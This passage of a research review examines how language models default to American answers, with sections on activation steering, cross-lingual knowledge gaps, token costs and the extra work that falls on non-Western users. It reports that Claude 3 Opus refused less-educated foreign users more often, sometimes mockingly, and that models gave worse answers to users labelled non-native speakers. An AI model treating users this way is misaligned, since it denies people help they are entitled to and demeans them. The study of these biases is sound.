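Veselovsky and colleagues found that the larger model had the smaller gap in both the Gemma and the Llama family, which suggests that size helps, but they compared only two pairs of models, all from 2024. Miao and colleagues found something similar with newer models. When told to work out the user's country before answering, the larger Qwen and Gemma models chose the right units nearly as often as they identified the country. The smaller versions still lagged behind.

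LocQA seems to show the reverse. When Mor-Lan and colleagues compared different sizes of the same models, the larger ones were more biased towards the United States, both before and after instruction tuning. The conflict probably comes partly from what the tests count. A model that has to choose between two options can't give extra answers, but in LocQA, a model that knows more countries' answers can list more of them. Every list that includes the American answer raises the model's bias score, so some of the extra bias in larger models may be intrusion, the mildest kind.

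Another result from Mor-Lan and colleagues is harder to explain with lists. They added the country to each question and examined the remaining errors. Among models that got more than 70 per cent right, the more accurate ones tended to have a larger share of errors that were American answers (a correlation of 0.64). They conclude that the preference for American answers is more than a fallback for missing knowledge, because it persists as other errors disappear.

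That seems right, but the American share of errors can grow while the number of American errors falls. Suppose a weak model makes 40 errors in 100 questions, 8 of them American answers, and a strong model makes 10 errors, 4 of them American. The American share doubles from 20 to 40 per cent, but users get half as many wrong American answers. The correlation therefore shows which errors are hardest to remove, but not that stronger models make more of them.

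A better model can also have a larger gap because it has more knowledge to bring out. Of the three models that Arif and colleagues tested, Llama 3.1 8B improved least when the prompt named the country. It also did worst with the country named, with 58 per cent of its advice fitting the local custom, compared with 75 per cent for Qwen 3.5 27B. These models come from different developers, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of size.

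Results for newer commercial models are mixed. Across all three kinds of instruction in Wang and Suresh's audit, GPT-5.4 described American rules in 25 per cent of its replies to English prompts, less often than any other American-made model. Gemini 3 Flash did so in 54 per cent, slightly more often than the much older and smaller Llama 3.1 8B. Ceron and colleagues' failure rate of roughly 9 per cent also comes from models released in 2026. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, which are newer still, missed about a quarter of the country-dependent questions in INCLUDE-2.0, though perhaps not always because they assumed the wrong country. These rates may not hold for the stronger models released since.

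More capable models should improve most where the language or the conversation points clearly to one country, because they can learn to use that clue. A question in Spanish that asks only for the emergency number will still give them no such clue.

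## Whether the missing knowledge is really there

A localization gap points to hidden knowledge only if the explicit prompt brings out something the model had already learned. The prompt might instead narrow the choices enough for the model to guess correctly, or supply the answer. Models also get many local questions wrong even when the prompt names the country, either because they never learned the facts or because they can't retrieve them.

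### What it takes to have a capability

Philosophers often analyse an ability in terms of what would happen if someone tried to use it. A woman sitting at her desk can swim as long as she would stay afloat if she got into the water and tried. On this view, a language model knows a fact if it would reliably give the right answer under suitable conditions, as GPT-4o does with pumpkins once the question mentions Japan.

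Judging whether a model has a piece of knowledge requires a standard of reliability. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026), a paper on training models to reason, sorts tasks by the probability that a model gets them right with a fixed amount of computation. If the probability is practically zero, the task is out of the model's reach. If it is above a chosen threshold, the model has the capability and its successes are not just lucky guesses. Tasks that the model sometimes gets right fall in between. Evaluators also have to allow for luck, since random guessing on a test with four options is right a quarter of the time. A single failure shows little either. According to *Data and Evaluation Closed-Loop for Model Capability Enhancement* (2026), it may result from ambiguous wording, unstable output or a fault in the software that reads the answers, so evaluators should look for stable patterns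 across groups of similar questions.

It is harder to say which conditions are suitable, but they can't include telling the model the answer. GPT-4 scored high on NormAd when the prompt stated the rule of etiquette, which shows that it could apply the rule but not that it already knew it. Naming the country is also a hint, though it gives away much less.

### How much the country's name gives away

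In one question, Veselovsky and colleagues asked what the most common alcoholic drink is "around here" and offered rakı and whiskey as options. If the prompt begins "I live in Turkey", a model can get this right by rejecting the American-sounding option, without knowing what people in Turkey drink. Every question had one American option, so this shortcut could have worked throughout the test.

Veselovsky and colleagues added their five-option questions to rule out the possibility that a model only knows to avoid the American answer. Such a model would guess among the other four options and score about 25 per cent, but Gemma 2 9B scored at least 84 per cent when the country was named.

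The model can still take another shortcut and pick whichever option sounds Turkish. That requires some knowledge of Turkey, but less than the score suggests. It is easier to pick Istanbul from a list that includes Chicago and Paris than to pick the right city from five Turkish ones.

In *Probing Factual Knowledge Transfer with Training Data Interventions*, Oji, Braun and colleagues (2026) measured how much such shortcuts can matter. They tested small models on facts such as where a person died, offering one right answer and four wrong ones. They either drew the wrong answers at random from the answers to similar questions or chose ones close to the right answer, such as other Iranian cities for an Iranian poet. When they asked one model in Persian about facts on Iranian and other Persian subjects that it had got right in English, it got 55 per cent right with random alternatives but only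 25 per cent with close ones, where guessing would get 20. Gemma's five-option scores would probably also fall if every option came from the same country, though they might fall less because Gemma is larger.

### Locating the country inside the model

Researchers can also change a model's computation directly, without adding any words to the prompt. Gemma 2 9B passes each token through 42 layers. After each layer the token has a hidden state, a long list of numbers that the next layer works on. If *h*ᵢ⁽ʲ⁾ is the state of token *i* after layer *j*, then

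*h*ᵢ⁽ʲ⁾ = *h*ᵢ⁽ʲ⁻¹⁾ + *g*⁽ʲ⁾(*h*₁⁽ʲ⁻¹⁾, …, *h*ᵢ⁽ʲ⁻¹⁾).

Each layer therefore adds something to a token's state, based on that token and all the earlier ones. The last token's final state determines the probabilities for the next word.

Veselovsky and colleagues used a method called activation patching to find the layers where the country affects the answer. For a question in Russian about common first names, it works like this:

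1. They run a source prompt that names the country and labels the options A and B. They save the last token's hidden state after one of the layers.
2. They run a target prompt, which asks the same question without the country and labels the options 1 and 2. At the same layer, they replace the last token's state with the saved one and let the remaining layers run.
3. They record the probability of each label as the answer.
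4. They repeat this for every layer.

The different labels show what the copied state contained. If the model answers "B", the state already held the source prompt's finished answer. If it keeps choosing the number next to "George", the copy made no difference. But if it switches to the number next to "Sergey", the copied state contained information that the model used to answer the target question.

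Copying an early layer changed little, because later layers could still use information from the rest of the target prompt. Copying a late layer made the model answer with the source prompt's letter. Between these extremes, the probability of the local answer in the target prompt jumped when layer 23 was copied and dropped again at layer 30. The same layers mattered when the source prompt's only clue was its language, but the effect was weaker.

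However, the copied state may not have carried anything about Russia. If the options stayed in the same order, it could have carried only "the second one". Patching alone doesn't rule this out, but the next experiment makes it unlikely.

### Steering the model without naming the country

In activation steering, researchers add the same list of numbers to the model's hidden state for every question. Veselovsky and colleagues built this steering vector by running many questions with and without a sentence naming the country, and recording the last token's state at a chosen layer. They averaged the states for each set and subtracted one average from the other:

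*v* = (average state with the country named) − (average state without it).

They then asked new questions without naming the country and added α*v* to each state *h*, where α sets the strength. Anything specific to one question, such as the position of the right answer, should mostly cancel out in the averages.

The table shows the percentage of Gemma 2 9B's answers that fit the country. The steering vectors were built from prompts in the local languages. The last column gives the improvement from steering as a share of the improvement from naming the country.

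| Questions | Country not named | Steered | Country named | Share of gap recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cities | 42.6 | 79.7 | 100.0 | 65% |
| First names | 60.7 | 73.7 | 90.9 | 43% |
| Food, drink, traditions and laws | 55.7 | 60.6 | 78.6 | 21% |
| CulturalBench | 75.2 | 76.9 | 86.0 | 16% |

Steering worked best on cities and names, where the model only had to match a word to a country. It recovered at most a fifth of the gap on customs and laws, which are closer to what people ask about. These figures may be slightly too high, since they come from whichever layer and steering strength gave the best results.

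The vectors also worked on topics they were not built from. A vector built only from questions about names raised the score on food, drink, traditions and laws to 63.5 per cent, more than the vector built from all the topics did. The names vector seems to represent something like "answer for this country" rather than answers to particular questions.

A vector built from prompts that mention Turkey might still give the model a hint about the country. Veselovsky and colleagues therefore also tested each country with an average of only the other countries' vectors. On the five-option questions, this raised the share of answers that fit Turkey from 28.5 to 44.1 per cent. For Russia the share rose from 28.6 to 56.5 per cent, but for France only from 23.3 to 29.2 per cent.

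In the two-option test, such a vector seems to have worked partly by pushing the model away from American answers, since the average of the other four countries' vectors helped most on American questions when the researchers subtracted it. In the five-option test, the average helped most when they added it, and the share of American answers to English questions rose from 21.9 to 37.1 per cent. This result fits a vector that makes the model answer for the country the prompt's language suggests.

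These experiments are good evidence that Gemma 2 9B had learned many of the associations it failed to use. One vector can't contain the right answers to hundreds of different questions, so the model must have supplied them. But the experiments don't show that everything an explicit prompt brings out was already in the model in the same sense. Steering recovered less than half of the gap on three of the four sets, either because adding a vector at one layer is a crude method or because the country's name also helps the model recall facts at earlier layers. The experiments also provide no evidence about questions that the model still gets wrong when it knows the country.

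### Questions that models miss in both languages

INCLUDE-2.0 has the most direct evidence on those questions. Its exam questions come from 86 countries and are in 91 languages, each with an English translation. Every prompt includes the country the question comes from, so a wrong answer is probably not just a result of the model answering for the wrong country.

Romanou and colleagues looked for facts that current models lack altogether. They call a question "knowledge-dark" if 23 models, taken together, do no better than chance on it in either the original language or English. Of the questions that concern a particular place and have one fixed answer, 13.6 per cent were knowledge-dark.

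The dark questions cluster in certain countries. They make up 34 per cent of the questions from Ghana, 30 per cent of those from Nigeria and 25 per cent of those from Ethiopia. The exams differ between countries, so harder or more specialized questions may explain part of this. Models that guess should be right a quarter of the time, but accuracy was significantly lower than that on about half of the dark questions from Ghana and Nigeria. Ignorance alone wouldn't produce this result, so many models must have chosen the same wrong answer. The models may have learned the same error, or the answer key or the translation may be wrong.

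A question can count as dark even if some models answer it correctly. The 23 models include four commercial ones and 19 open-weight ones, some of them very small. If all four commercial models answered a question correctly and the rest got it wrong, the combined accuracy would be 17 per cent, and the question would still be dark. The 13.6 per cent is therefore a better guide to what models in general lack than to what the best ones lack.

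The next table gives results for individual models, which are more informative on this point. It shows the percentage of questions that each model got right in both languages, in only one or in neither. It covers all the questions that depend on a place, including those whose answer varies by country. The first and last columns follow from the accuracies that Romanou and colleagues report.

| Model | Right in both | Only in the original language | Only in English | Wrong in both |
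|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 65.3 | 13.6 | 3.8 | 17.3 |
| GPT-5.5 | 65.2 | 11.6 | 4.4 | 18.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 61.3 | 11.6 | 6.6 | 20.5 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 55.6 | 12.3 | 8.0 | 24.1 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 53.2 | 11.7 | 7.8 | 27.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 19.9 | 13.0 | 24.0 | 43.1 |

The two middle columns seem to show knowledge that the model has but can access in only one language. Some of this is luck, because a model guessing independently in each language would get 37.5 per cent of four-option questions right in exactly one. But luck should favour neither language, and the commercial models did better in the original language. Romanou and colleagues compared the two columns for each combination of commercial model and language. The difference was significant in 210 cases, and the original language was ahead in 208 of them. For the open-weight models, English was ahead in 674 of 855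 cases.

Poor translation probably explains only part of why the commercial models did worse in English. GPT-5.5 wrote the translations, and people did not check them all. But switching to English lowered GPT-5.5's score by only 2.7 points on questions that have the same answer everywhere, compared with 9.1 points on questions about knowledge found mainly in local sources, such as traditional instruments and folk customs. The drops were 1.0 and 6.2 points for Claude Opus 4.7, and 5.6 and 11.9 points for Gemini 3.5 Flash. Asking in the local language seems to help the models recall local facts, although the names of dishes and customs may also be harder to translate than mathematics.

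Weaker models show the opposite pattern, missing questions in the original language that they get right in English. When asked in the original language, Llama 3.1 8B missed 57.5 per cent of the place-related questions it got right in English, and 54.2 per cent of such questions with the same answer everywhere. These rates are similar, so its main problem is evidently that it handles many of these languages badly, not that its local knowledge is available only in English.

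In some languages even the best models do little better than guessing. Gemini 3.5 Flash had the highest average across all languages but got only 23 per cent right in Oromo, which tens of millions of people speak, mostly in Ethiopia. The best score by any model there was 27 per cent. The models may lack the language, the facts or both. Low scores on more complex tests are even harder to interpret. *CulturALL* (Lin, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) tests multilingual and multicultural competence on grounded tasks, which a model can also fail because it doesn't apply what it knows.

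### Separate stores or noisier answers

There are two main explanations for why a model answers a question correctly in one language but not in another. The fact may be tied to the language the model learned it in, so asking in another language doesn't retrieve it. Or the model may draw on the same knowledge in both languages but answer less consistently in one.

Aggarwal, Tanmay and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models' Factuality Depends on the Language of Inquiry*, argue for the first. They put about 800 questions, such as which country Mumbai is in, to 14 models in 13 languages. Several models correctly answered that the artist Rashed Al Shashai is from Saudi Arabia when asked in Arabic, but not in English or Swahili. Llama 3 70B made errors on 2.4 per cent of questions in the language of the country concerned and on 9.9 per cent in other languages. For Gemma 2 9B the figures were 5.0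 and 22.3 per cent.

However, the comparison favours the country's own language. The answer to every Arabic question in the "own language" group is Saudi Arabia. A model that had never heard of the artist could guess this from the language alone, but the same guess would be wrong in the other group. Some of the other errors seem to come from misreading names rather than not knowing facts. Llama 3 70B placed Dijon in France when asked in English, but in Hindi it mistook the name for part of "Rio de Janeiro" and answered Brazil.

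*ECLeKTic* (2025) avoids the guessing problem by asking about facts from Wikipedia articles that exist in only one of the languages it tests. A model gets credit for a question only if it answers correctly in both the article's language and another one. Piratla, Jain and colleagues (2025) report in *Rethinking Cross-Lingual Gaps via Response Variance* that Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5 each scored about 51 per cent and DeepSeek-R1 scored 24 per cent. These scores understate how much knowledge carries over between languages, because facts that a model didn't know in any language also count as failures.

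Piratla and colleagues defend the second explanation. In their model, each possible answer *y* has a score *z*ᵧ, and the language model gives that answer with a probability proportional to e^(α*z*ᵧ). If changing the language only makes the answers noisier, it lowers α, which spreads the probability more evenly but leaves the same answer most likely. If changing the language puts the knowledge out of reach, it alters the scores themselves, and a different answer becomes most likely.

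The two accounts predict opposite effects from asking repeatedly and taking the most common answer. This makes the answers agree more across languages if they are only noisy, and less if the model favours a different answer in each language. Suppose the model gives the right answer 60 per cent of the time in some language and the same wrong answer otherwise. The majority of 11 answers will be right about 75 per cent of the time. If the right answer comes up only 40 per cent of the time, the majority will be right only about 25 per cent of the time.

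The researchers collected ten answers to each question in each language. As they combined more answers, results in the original language and the others steadily converged. They estimate that noise accounts for about 90 per cent of the ECLeKTic questions and 95 per cent of those in a multiple-choice test that mixed languages. As also predicted, the gap between languages almost disappeared when a model answered very consistently in the original language.

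Those percentages are shares of all the questions, including ones that a model got right in every language, not of its errors. They also measure agreement rather than correctness, so the same wrong answer in Hindi and Hebrew would count in favour of the noise explanation. For ECLeKTic, the researchers compared numerical summaries of the answers' meanings, which may treat two nearby years as almost the same answer. Answers that scatter around the right year are little help to someone who asks when an organization was founded. Piratla and colleagues add that their results may apply only to languages with plenty of training text.

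Their appendix suggests that much of the noise comes from translating the names of people and places. When they left the names in the original language and translated the rest of the question, two Gemini 2.0 models recovered 60 to 70 per cent of their lost accuracy. The models apparently had trouble recognizing the translated names, as in the Dijon example. But a name in Hindi script is also a clue that the question is about India, so better recognition may not account for the whole improvement.

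Evidence from inside the models partly supports the first explanation. Lim, Aji and Cohn (2025), in *Language-Specific Latent Process Hinders Cross-Lingual Performance*, decoded the hidden states of Gemma 2 and Qwen 2.5 models into words at intermediate layers. The smaller models mostly worked in a representation shared between languages and close to English, while the larger ones moved towards the language of the question. Answers differed more between languages when a model moved further from the shared representation, though less so in larger models. Steering the models towards English made their answers in other languages more like their English ones and improved the smaller models' scores. Steering them away from English made the answers diverge and reduced accuracy. A model can therefore share knowledge between languages and still fail to use it when it works too much within one of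 them.

### Removing the facts from the training data

All of these studies test finished models, and nobody outside the developers knows exactly what most of them were trained on. Oji and colleagues controlled the training data by training their own models. They started with a 572-million-parameter model trained only on English text and code, and trained it further on about 60 billion tokens of Persian. For a second version, they first deleted every Persian sentence that mentioned the subjects of their 500 test facts. If that version still got those facts right in Persian, they must have carried over from English.

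With close alternatives as the wrong answers, accuracy in Persian was as follows:

| Training | Accuracy in Persian |
|---|---|
| English only | 26.0% |
| Persian added, sentences about the subjects deleted | 32.4% |
| Persian added in full | 46.6% |
| Persian added, a similar amount of unrelated text deleted | 47.2% |

The last row shows that deleting text did no harm in itself. Learning from both languages raised accuracy by about 21 points over the English-only model, but only 6 of those points remained when the model had to rely on what it had read in English. So some knowledge crossed between the languages, but most of the gain came directly from Persian text.

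Facts about world-famous subjects transferred from English to Persian more often than facts about Persian subjects. When the model with deletions got a fact right in English, it also got it right in Persian 41.5 per cent of the time for famous subjects and 25.0 per cent for Persian ones. The typical Persian subject appeared only 284 times in its English training text, compared with about 196,000 times for the typical famous one. Asked in English about the Persian subjects, the model got only 21 per cent right, about what guessing would achieve, so in most cases it had no knowledge to transfer.

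This result is compatible with the findings of Piratla and colleagues, who studied much larger models trained on far more text in every language. A large model may have learned a Persian fact well enough for noise to be the main obstacle to a correct answer, while a small one never learned it. The experiment also covers only one pair of languages, which use different scripts. Still, it shows that a model can do badly on local facts because its training data contained too little about them, and better prompts can't make up for that.

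### Which failures better prompting could fix

When a model answers for the wrong country, naming the right one fixes the answer as long as the model has the fact, and the steering experiments suggest that it often does. Users can also partly fix noisy answers by asking several times and taking the most common answer, or by rephrasing an unfamiliar name, but this takes more effort and helps only when the right answer is already the most likely.

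Asking in a second language can help, but how much depends on which language the user already writes in. With the four commercial models in INCLUDE-2.0, people who write in the local language could gain at most 4 to 8 points by also asking in English, and only if they could always tell which of the two answers was right. People who ask in English could gain 12 to 14 points by also asking in the local language, but many of them can't write it. With Llama 3.1 8B, local-language users could gain up to 24 points by also asking in English.

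Telling the model to think in another language is easier but recovers much less. Kang and Kim (2025), in *LLMs Are Globally Multilingual Yet Locally Monolingual*, gave Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite factual questions from Korean tests. It got 78.1 per cent right in Korean and 67.6 per cent in English translation. When they asked in English but told it to think in Korean and answer in English, it got 69.3 per cent, recovering about a sixth of the loss. On questions from Chinese-language tests, the same kind of instruction recovered about 30 per cent.

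The commercial models got 17 to 24 per cent of place-related questions wrong in both languages, even though the prompt named the country. Each model was tested on only one wording of each question per language, so it would probably answer some of them correctly with other wordings or more time to reason. The remaining errors, which prompting can't fix, involve facts that the model never learned or learned wrongly.

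## Whether the extra work falls on non-Western users

When a model answers for the wrong country but has the facts for the right one, the user can usually get a better answer by saying where they are. A Kenyan who asks in English about the minimum wage often needs to do this, while an American seldom does, because models tend to assume the United States.

The extra work includes noticing that the answer assumes another country, knowing that more context would help, and supplying that context again whenever it matters. The user may also have to check the new answer, and someone has to pay for the additional text and data. Some of these steps take seconds, but others depend on knowledge the user may not have.

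### Noticing the wrong country

Supplying the context is the easy part. One sentence such as "I live in Turkey" is often enough, and anyone who can write the question can write that too, so calling this "expert prompting" overstates the skill it takes. Adding the sentence to ten questions a week, at three seconds each, takes 26 minutes a year.

Noticing that an answer describes the wrong country is probably harder. Mor-Lan and colleagues separate fluency, the ability to write well in a language, from localization, the ability to give answers that fit the places where people speak it. A model that writes good Indonesian writes it just as well when describing an American rule, so the quality of the writing doesn't reveal the mistake. People also tend to ask about things they don't know, which makes mistakes harder for them to spot.

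Users can spot a wrong answer more easily when it names the country it applies to. When a model answered the French question about the constitution with an American date, it named the United States in the same sentence, so a reader in Lyon could see what had gone wrong. A bare "911" in reply to a question in Spanish doesn't indicate which country it is for. Errors are also easier to catch when they concern everyday life. In Cohere's *Why Cultural Awareness is Essential for Global AI* (2026), a survey of AI users, someone from Egypt complained that a model's estimates of the average cost of a wedding had nothing to do with real costs there. Someone who has paid for a wedding in Cairo can recognize that error, but few people would notice a wrong deadline for a tax form, because they don't know the date before they look it up.

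A user who notices the problem may not know how to fix it. They might conclude that the model has no information about their country and give up, or ask again in the same words. Even naming the country in the question doesn't guarantee a correct answer, so careful users have to check the second answer too.

### What users in Kenya and Nigeria report

In *Alignment Debt*, Oyemike, Akpan and Hervé-Berdys (2025) surveyed 411 AI users, 282 in Kenya and 129 in Nigeria. They use the term "alignment debt" for the work people do to make up for a system that doesn't fit their circumstances. In one question, they asked respondents what challenges or concerns they had with AI tools and let them select several answers, which they then sorted into four types.

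| Type of problem | Respondents affected | Complaints it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Cultural and linguistic | 51.9% | Misunderstands accent or language, lacks cultural awareness, seems biased, judgmental or rude |
| Infrastructural | 43.1% | Needs a stronger internet signal, loads slowly |
| Epistemic | 33.8% | Gives wrong answers or misinformation, doesn't show sources or reasoning |
| Interaction | 14.0% | Trouble with prompting or being understood |

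Interaction, which includes learning to prompt, was the least common type, partly because it covers only one complaint, while the cultural and linguistic type covers four. The ranking therefore gives only limited support to the view that writing a better prompt is a small part of the burden. As a single complaint, trouble with prompting was more common than wrong answers (9.2 per cent) or misinformation (8.8 per cent), though those two figures can only include errors that people noticed.

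Much of what the survey measured has little to do with a model's assumptions about the user's country. A better prompt would not fix a weak signal, for example. The most common cultural or linguistic complaint, at 29.0 per cent, was that the tool misunderstood the user's accent or language. Lack of cultural awareness, which is closer to the localization gap, came to 21.2 per cent.

Among people with epistemic problems, 91.5 per cent said they checked answers against other sources, compared with 80.8 per cent of the rest. Unreliable answers may make people check more, but people who check more also find more errors, and a single survey can't separate the two effects. No other type of problem was significantly linked to checking. People with connection problems reported checking slightly less often than others (80.7 against 87.2 per cent), but this could be chance. If the difference is real,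 it is probably because checking uses the same slow or expensive connection.

These percentages describe 385 of the 411 respondents. Oyemike and colleagues left out six people who selected only a privacy complaint and twenty who selected only "Other". Counting those 26 as having none of the four problems would lower the figures slightly, for example from 51.9 to 48.7 per cent for the cultural and linguistic type. The exclusions matter more for the statement that every measurable respondent had at least one problem, because the researchers had removed everyone whose answers fitted none of the types.

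Respondents came mainly through social media advertising. About 95 per cent were under 35 and 85 per cent had been through higher education, so Oyemike and colleagues think the burden is probably heavier for the wider population. That seems plausible, but the survey has no Western comparison group. Western users also get wrong answers and wait for slow ones, so these figures can't show whether Kenyans and Nigerians do more work, or how much more.

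### The languages people write in

A model's guess about the user's country depends heavily on the language of the question, so the language people choose matters. For *How People Use ChatGPT*, Roy Chowdhury and Garimella (2026) collected the complete ChatGPT histories of 1,252 people in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan, comprising 202,590 conversations from December 2022 to February 2026.

Outside Brazil, users mostly wrote in English. In India, English accounted for 88.6 per cent of conversations in which people gave ChatGPT a task and 68.7 per cent of those in which they mainly shared feelings or reflections. The figures were 96.2 and 85.4 per cent in Nigeria, and 86.7 and 73.9 per cent in Pakistan. Brazilians used Portuguese in 85.2 and 76.3 per cent of the same two kinds of conversation. Most of the gap between the two kinds within each country came from differences in topic. The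 language-identification software is less reliable on Hindi and Urdu written in Latin letters, so the shares are approximate.

When a Nigerian writes in English, the model lacks the clue that a local language would give, so an American answer is more likely. A Brazilian who writes in Portuguese has less to explain, because most Portuguese speakers live in Brazil and models favour Brazil, as Mor-Lan and colleagues found. The amount of extra work can therefore differ considerably between non-Western groups.

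The histories also suggest that many users supply personal context without thinking of it as prompting. For each country, one of the researchers read 100 conversations that a classifier had labelled as expressive, and nearly all of them combined something personal with a request. One user in India described a long-distance relationship at length and then asked whether the age gap was acceptable in India, mentioning the country in passing. The share of expressive conversations rose by 13.7 percentage points between users' first three active months and their last three. People may have learned that giving background gets them better answers, or newer versions of ChatGPT may have encouraged them to share more.

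However, the classifier overcounted expressive conversations. In a check against human labels, only 35 per cent of the conversations it labelled expressive were, so the true share is lower than the reported one. The study also did not set out to measure whether users name their country, which is different from describing their symptoms. Its participants do paid tasks online and agreed to share their histories, so they probably have more practice with chatbots than most people in their countries.

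Some users switch languages to get better answers. In a survey by Cohere, a company that develops language models, 89.5 per cent of respondents whose main language wasn't English switched away from it when using AI, usually to English, mainly because they thought the replies were better. The survey had only 81 respondents, roughly 67 of whom had a main language other than English, so the figure describes about 60 people. Cohere recruited respondents through social media and research communities. Most were fluent in English, and half worked in technology, where coding was the most frequent use. Programmers might well write to a coding assistant in English even if it worked equally well in their main language.

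The belief that models answer better in English is partly right. *Language Models Entangle Language and Culture* (2026) reports that several models consistently gave worse answers to the same questions in Hindi, Swahili and Hebrew than in English, Chinese and Brazilian Portuguese. Another language model graded the replies, so the researchers checked whether its scores were biased toward English. English replies translated into Hindi still scored higher than Hindi replies translated into English, which suggests the original Hindi replies really were worse.

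Switching to English can make answers about local facts worse, as the commercial models' results on INCLUDE-2.0 showed. Someone in Delhi may get better general advice in English but better answers about Indian customs in Hindi, so they would have to know which kind of question they were asking to choose the right language.

### Worse answers for people who seem less educated

A user can also get a worse answer to the same question because of who they seem to be. In *LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users*, Poole-Dayan, Roy and Kabbara (2024) put a short user biography before multiple-choice questions and compared the models' answers with those they gave without one. They tested GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3 8B on 817 questions about common misconceptions and 1,000 school science questions. On the misconception questions, all three models did significantly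 worse for users with little schooling and for non-native speakers of English, and worst for users who were both. The effect was smaller on the science questions, and for GPT-4 it wasn't significant.

Claude also refused to answer the less educated foreign users almost 11 per cent of the time, compared with 3.6 per cent when the prompt included no biography. The researchers judged about 44 per cent of its refusals to less educated users to be condescending or mocking, and in some cases it imitated broken English.

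A user's country mattered less than their education. When given biographies of highly educated users from the United States, Iran and China, GPT-4 and Llama 3 performed essentially the same across countries. Compared with having no biography, Claude did worse for the Iranian users but slightly better for the Chinese users. Differences between countries were larger among users with little education. A language model wrote most of the biographies, which were close to caricature, and few people introduce themselves before asking a science question. But chatbots that store facts about their users could create a similar situation.

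A more natural experiment produced weaker results. In *Native Design Bias*, Reusens, Borchert and colleagues (2024) showed 124 native and non-native English speakers tasks with the expected answers and had them write the prompts, collecting more than 12,000. On classification tasks with an objectively right answer, GPT-4o and a small Qwen model did better with native speakers' prompts, while the other three models did about equally well with both. When predicting product ratings, the models did better with non-native speakers' prompts. On writing tasks, they did equally well with both or better with non-native speakers' prompts.

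The researchers then told the models whether they were dealing with a native speaker. Claude 3 Sonnet's accuracy was 86 per cent for native speakers and 66 per cent for non-native speakers. When the researchers swapped the labels, the scores swapped too, so the label caused the loss rather than the quality of the English. Accuracy fell partly because Sonnet began answering some questions in Spanish, French or Indonesian. Context that a user expects to help can trigger a stereotype instead, though the other four models lost at most two points.

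In *Lost in Translation*, Zhou, Lin and Jurgens (2026) returned to the question with newer models. They had a language model translate real prompts that people wrote in Chinese into English at different levels of fluency, then collected answers to 5,000 of the translations from 34 open-weight models. The models seldom copied spelling or grammar mistakes into their replies, but vaguer and less organized prompts got vaguer and less organized answers. For each point that a prompt gained on a four-point fluency scale, the answer's quality rose by 0.04 to 0.14 on a five-point scale, depending on the aspect of fluency measured. Making a model ten times larger raised quality by about 0.21.

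Zhou and colleagues looked only at the first reply. A user can fix a poor reply in later messages, but the researchers argue that the extra turns, time and effort are an unfair burden. Their result probably combines the effect of imperfect English with that of underdeveloped requests, because one of the fluency scales rates how well a prompt develops its ideas. An underdeveloped request would get a worse answer even if a native speaker wrote it. The translations also lost a little of the original meaning, scoring 4.13 out of 5 when people compared them with the originals. No non-native speaker wrote them, so the experiment shows how models respond to imitations of imperfect English.

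### What the extra tokens cost

Model developers charge for API access by the token, and the same content takes more tokens in some languages than in others. *The Indic Token Tax in 2026* (Arimbur, Ghosh and Sam, 2026) counted tokens in 2,009 sentences that translators had translated into the languages of India. *The Invisible Language Tax* (Serval, 2026) used news articles in 124 translations. The table gives the number of tokens relative to English for the tokenizer that GPT-4o and the GPT-5 models share. Figures for the Indian languages come from Arimbur and colleagues, and the rest come from Serval.

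| Language | Tokens relative to English |
|---|---|
| Chinese (simplified) | 1.26 |
| Spanish | 1.26 |
| German | 1.30 |
| French | 1.36 |
| Arabic | 1.43 |
| Hindi | 1.57 |
| Basque | 1.61 |
| Wolof | 1.62 |
| Marathi | 1.82 |
| Tahitian | 2.08 |
| Khmer | 3.24 |
| Odia | 5.01 |
| Santali | 13.72 |

Small differences in such a table mean little, because the choice of translation can change the token count. In *Inherited Weights*, Câmara (2026) ran two Brazilian Portuguese translations of the Universal Declaration of Human Rights through the same tokenizer. One needed 15 per cent more tokens than English, and the other 22 per cent more.

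Arimbur and colleagues estimate the cost of a hypothetical customer service bot that handles 100,000 chats a month on GPT-4o. At November 2026 prices, it would cost about 57,000 rupees in English, 89,000 in Hindi and 284,000 in Odia. They assume that questions and replies both grow in proportion to the token counts. Any fixed instructions in English would narrow the gap.

The penalty depends on the tokenizer as much as on the language. GPT-4's older tokenizer needed 4.78 times as many tokens for Hindi as for English, three times GPT-4o's figure. The Indian developer Sarvam's tokenizer needs only 1.43 times as many for Odia. *Measuring the Tokenization Premium* (2026) found a ratio of 1.56 for Bengali with GPT-4o, but about 4.5 with the open-weight models Qwen2.5 and Mistral. People who run an open model on their own computer to avoid fees may therefore need much more memory for the same text.

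For African languages, *The African Language Tax* (Somide, 2026) reports ratios on GPT-5's tokenizer of 1.35 for Hausa, 1.54 for Swahili and 7.36 for Amharic. These aren't quite comparable with the other figures, because Somide compares tokens per word rather than tokens for the whole text. A language that packs more meaning into each word needs fewer words to say the same thing, so this measure overstates its cost. Even so, a large penalty for Amharic is very likely. Needing more tokens also slows replies, since a model produces text one token at a time, and reduces the length of document the model can take in. Costs also rise when a local currency falls against the dollar. By Somide's figures, the naira's fall raised the price of the same English workload in Nigeria by 51 per cent between January 2024 and June 2026.

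Most people who use a chatbot app have a free version or a subscription, so they don't pay by the token. Only 27 per cent of the respondents in Kenya and Nigeria used a paid version. Token costs may still affect users through slower replies or tighter limits, or lead a company to decide that a service in Amharic isn't worth offering.

Naming the country adds almost nothing to the bill. At the GPT-5 price that Arimbur and colleagues list, a ten-token sentence costs about a thousandth of a cent, and even several times that would be negligible. The language penalty applies to every message, including those where the country doesn't matter, so people would pay it even if there were no localization gap.

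### How well "non-Western" describes the people affected

The token figures don't divide cleanly between Western and non-Western languages. Serval found that French needed 31 to 58 per cent more tokens than English across seven tokenizers, while Chinese needed fewer than French on six of them. Basque needs about as many tokens as Hindi, and Breton needs about twice as many as English.

The same is true of a model's assumptions. In LocQA, models under-represented Australia and New Zealand as well as South Africa, so an Australian who asks in English may have to make the same correction as a Kenyan. Models can also favour countries other than the United States. On questions about leisure and culture, which include sports and retirement, Mor-Lan and colleagues found an American bias of only 0.07, but models showed a stronger preference among countries that share a language than on any other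 topic. A Bolivian who gets a Mexican answer has to do the same work as an Australian who gets an American one, and people don't agree on whether Bolivia belongs to the West. Europeans in Cohere's survey complained too. One German respondent mentioned mistakes with formality and grammatical gender, and a speaker of Kajkavian, a regional variety of Croatian, couldn't find out whether the number 11 tram was running.

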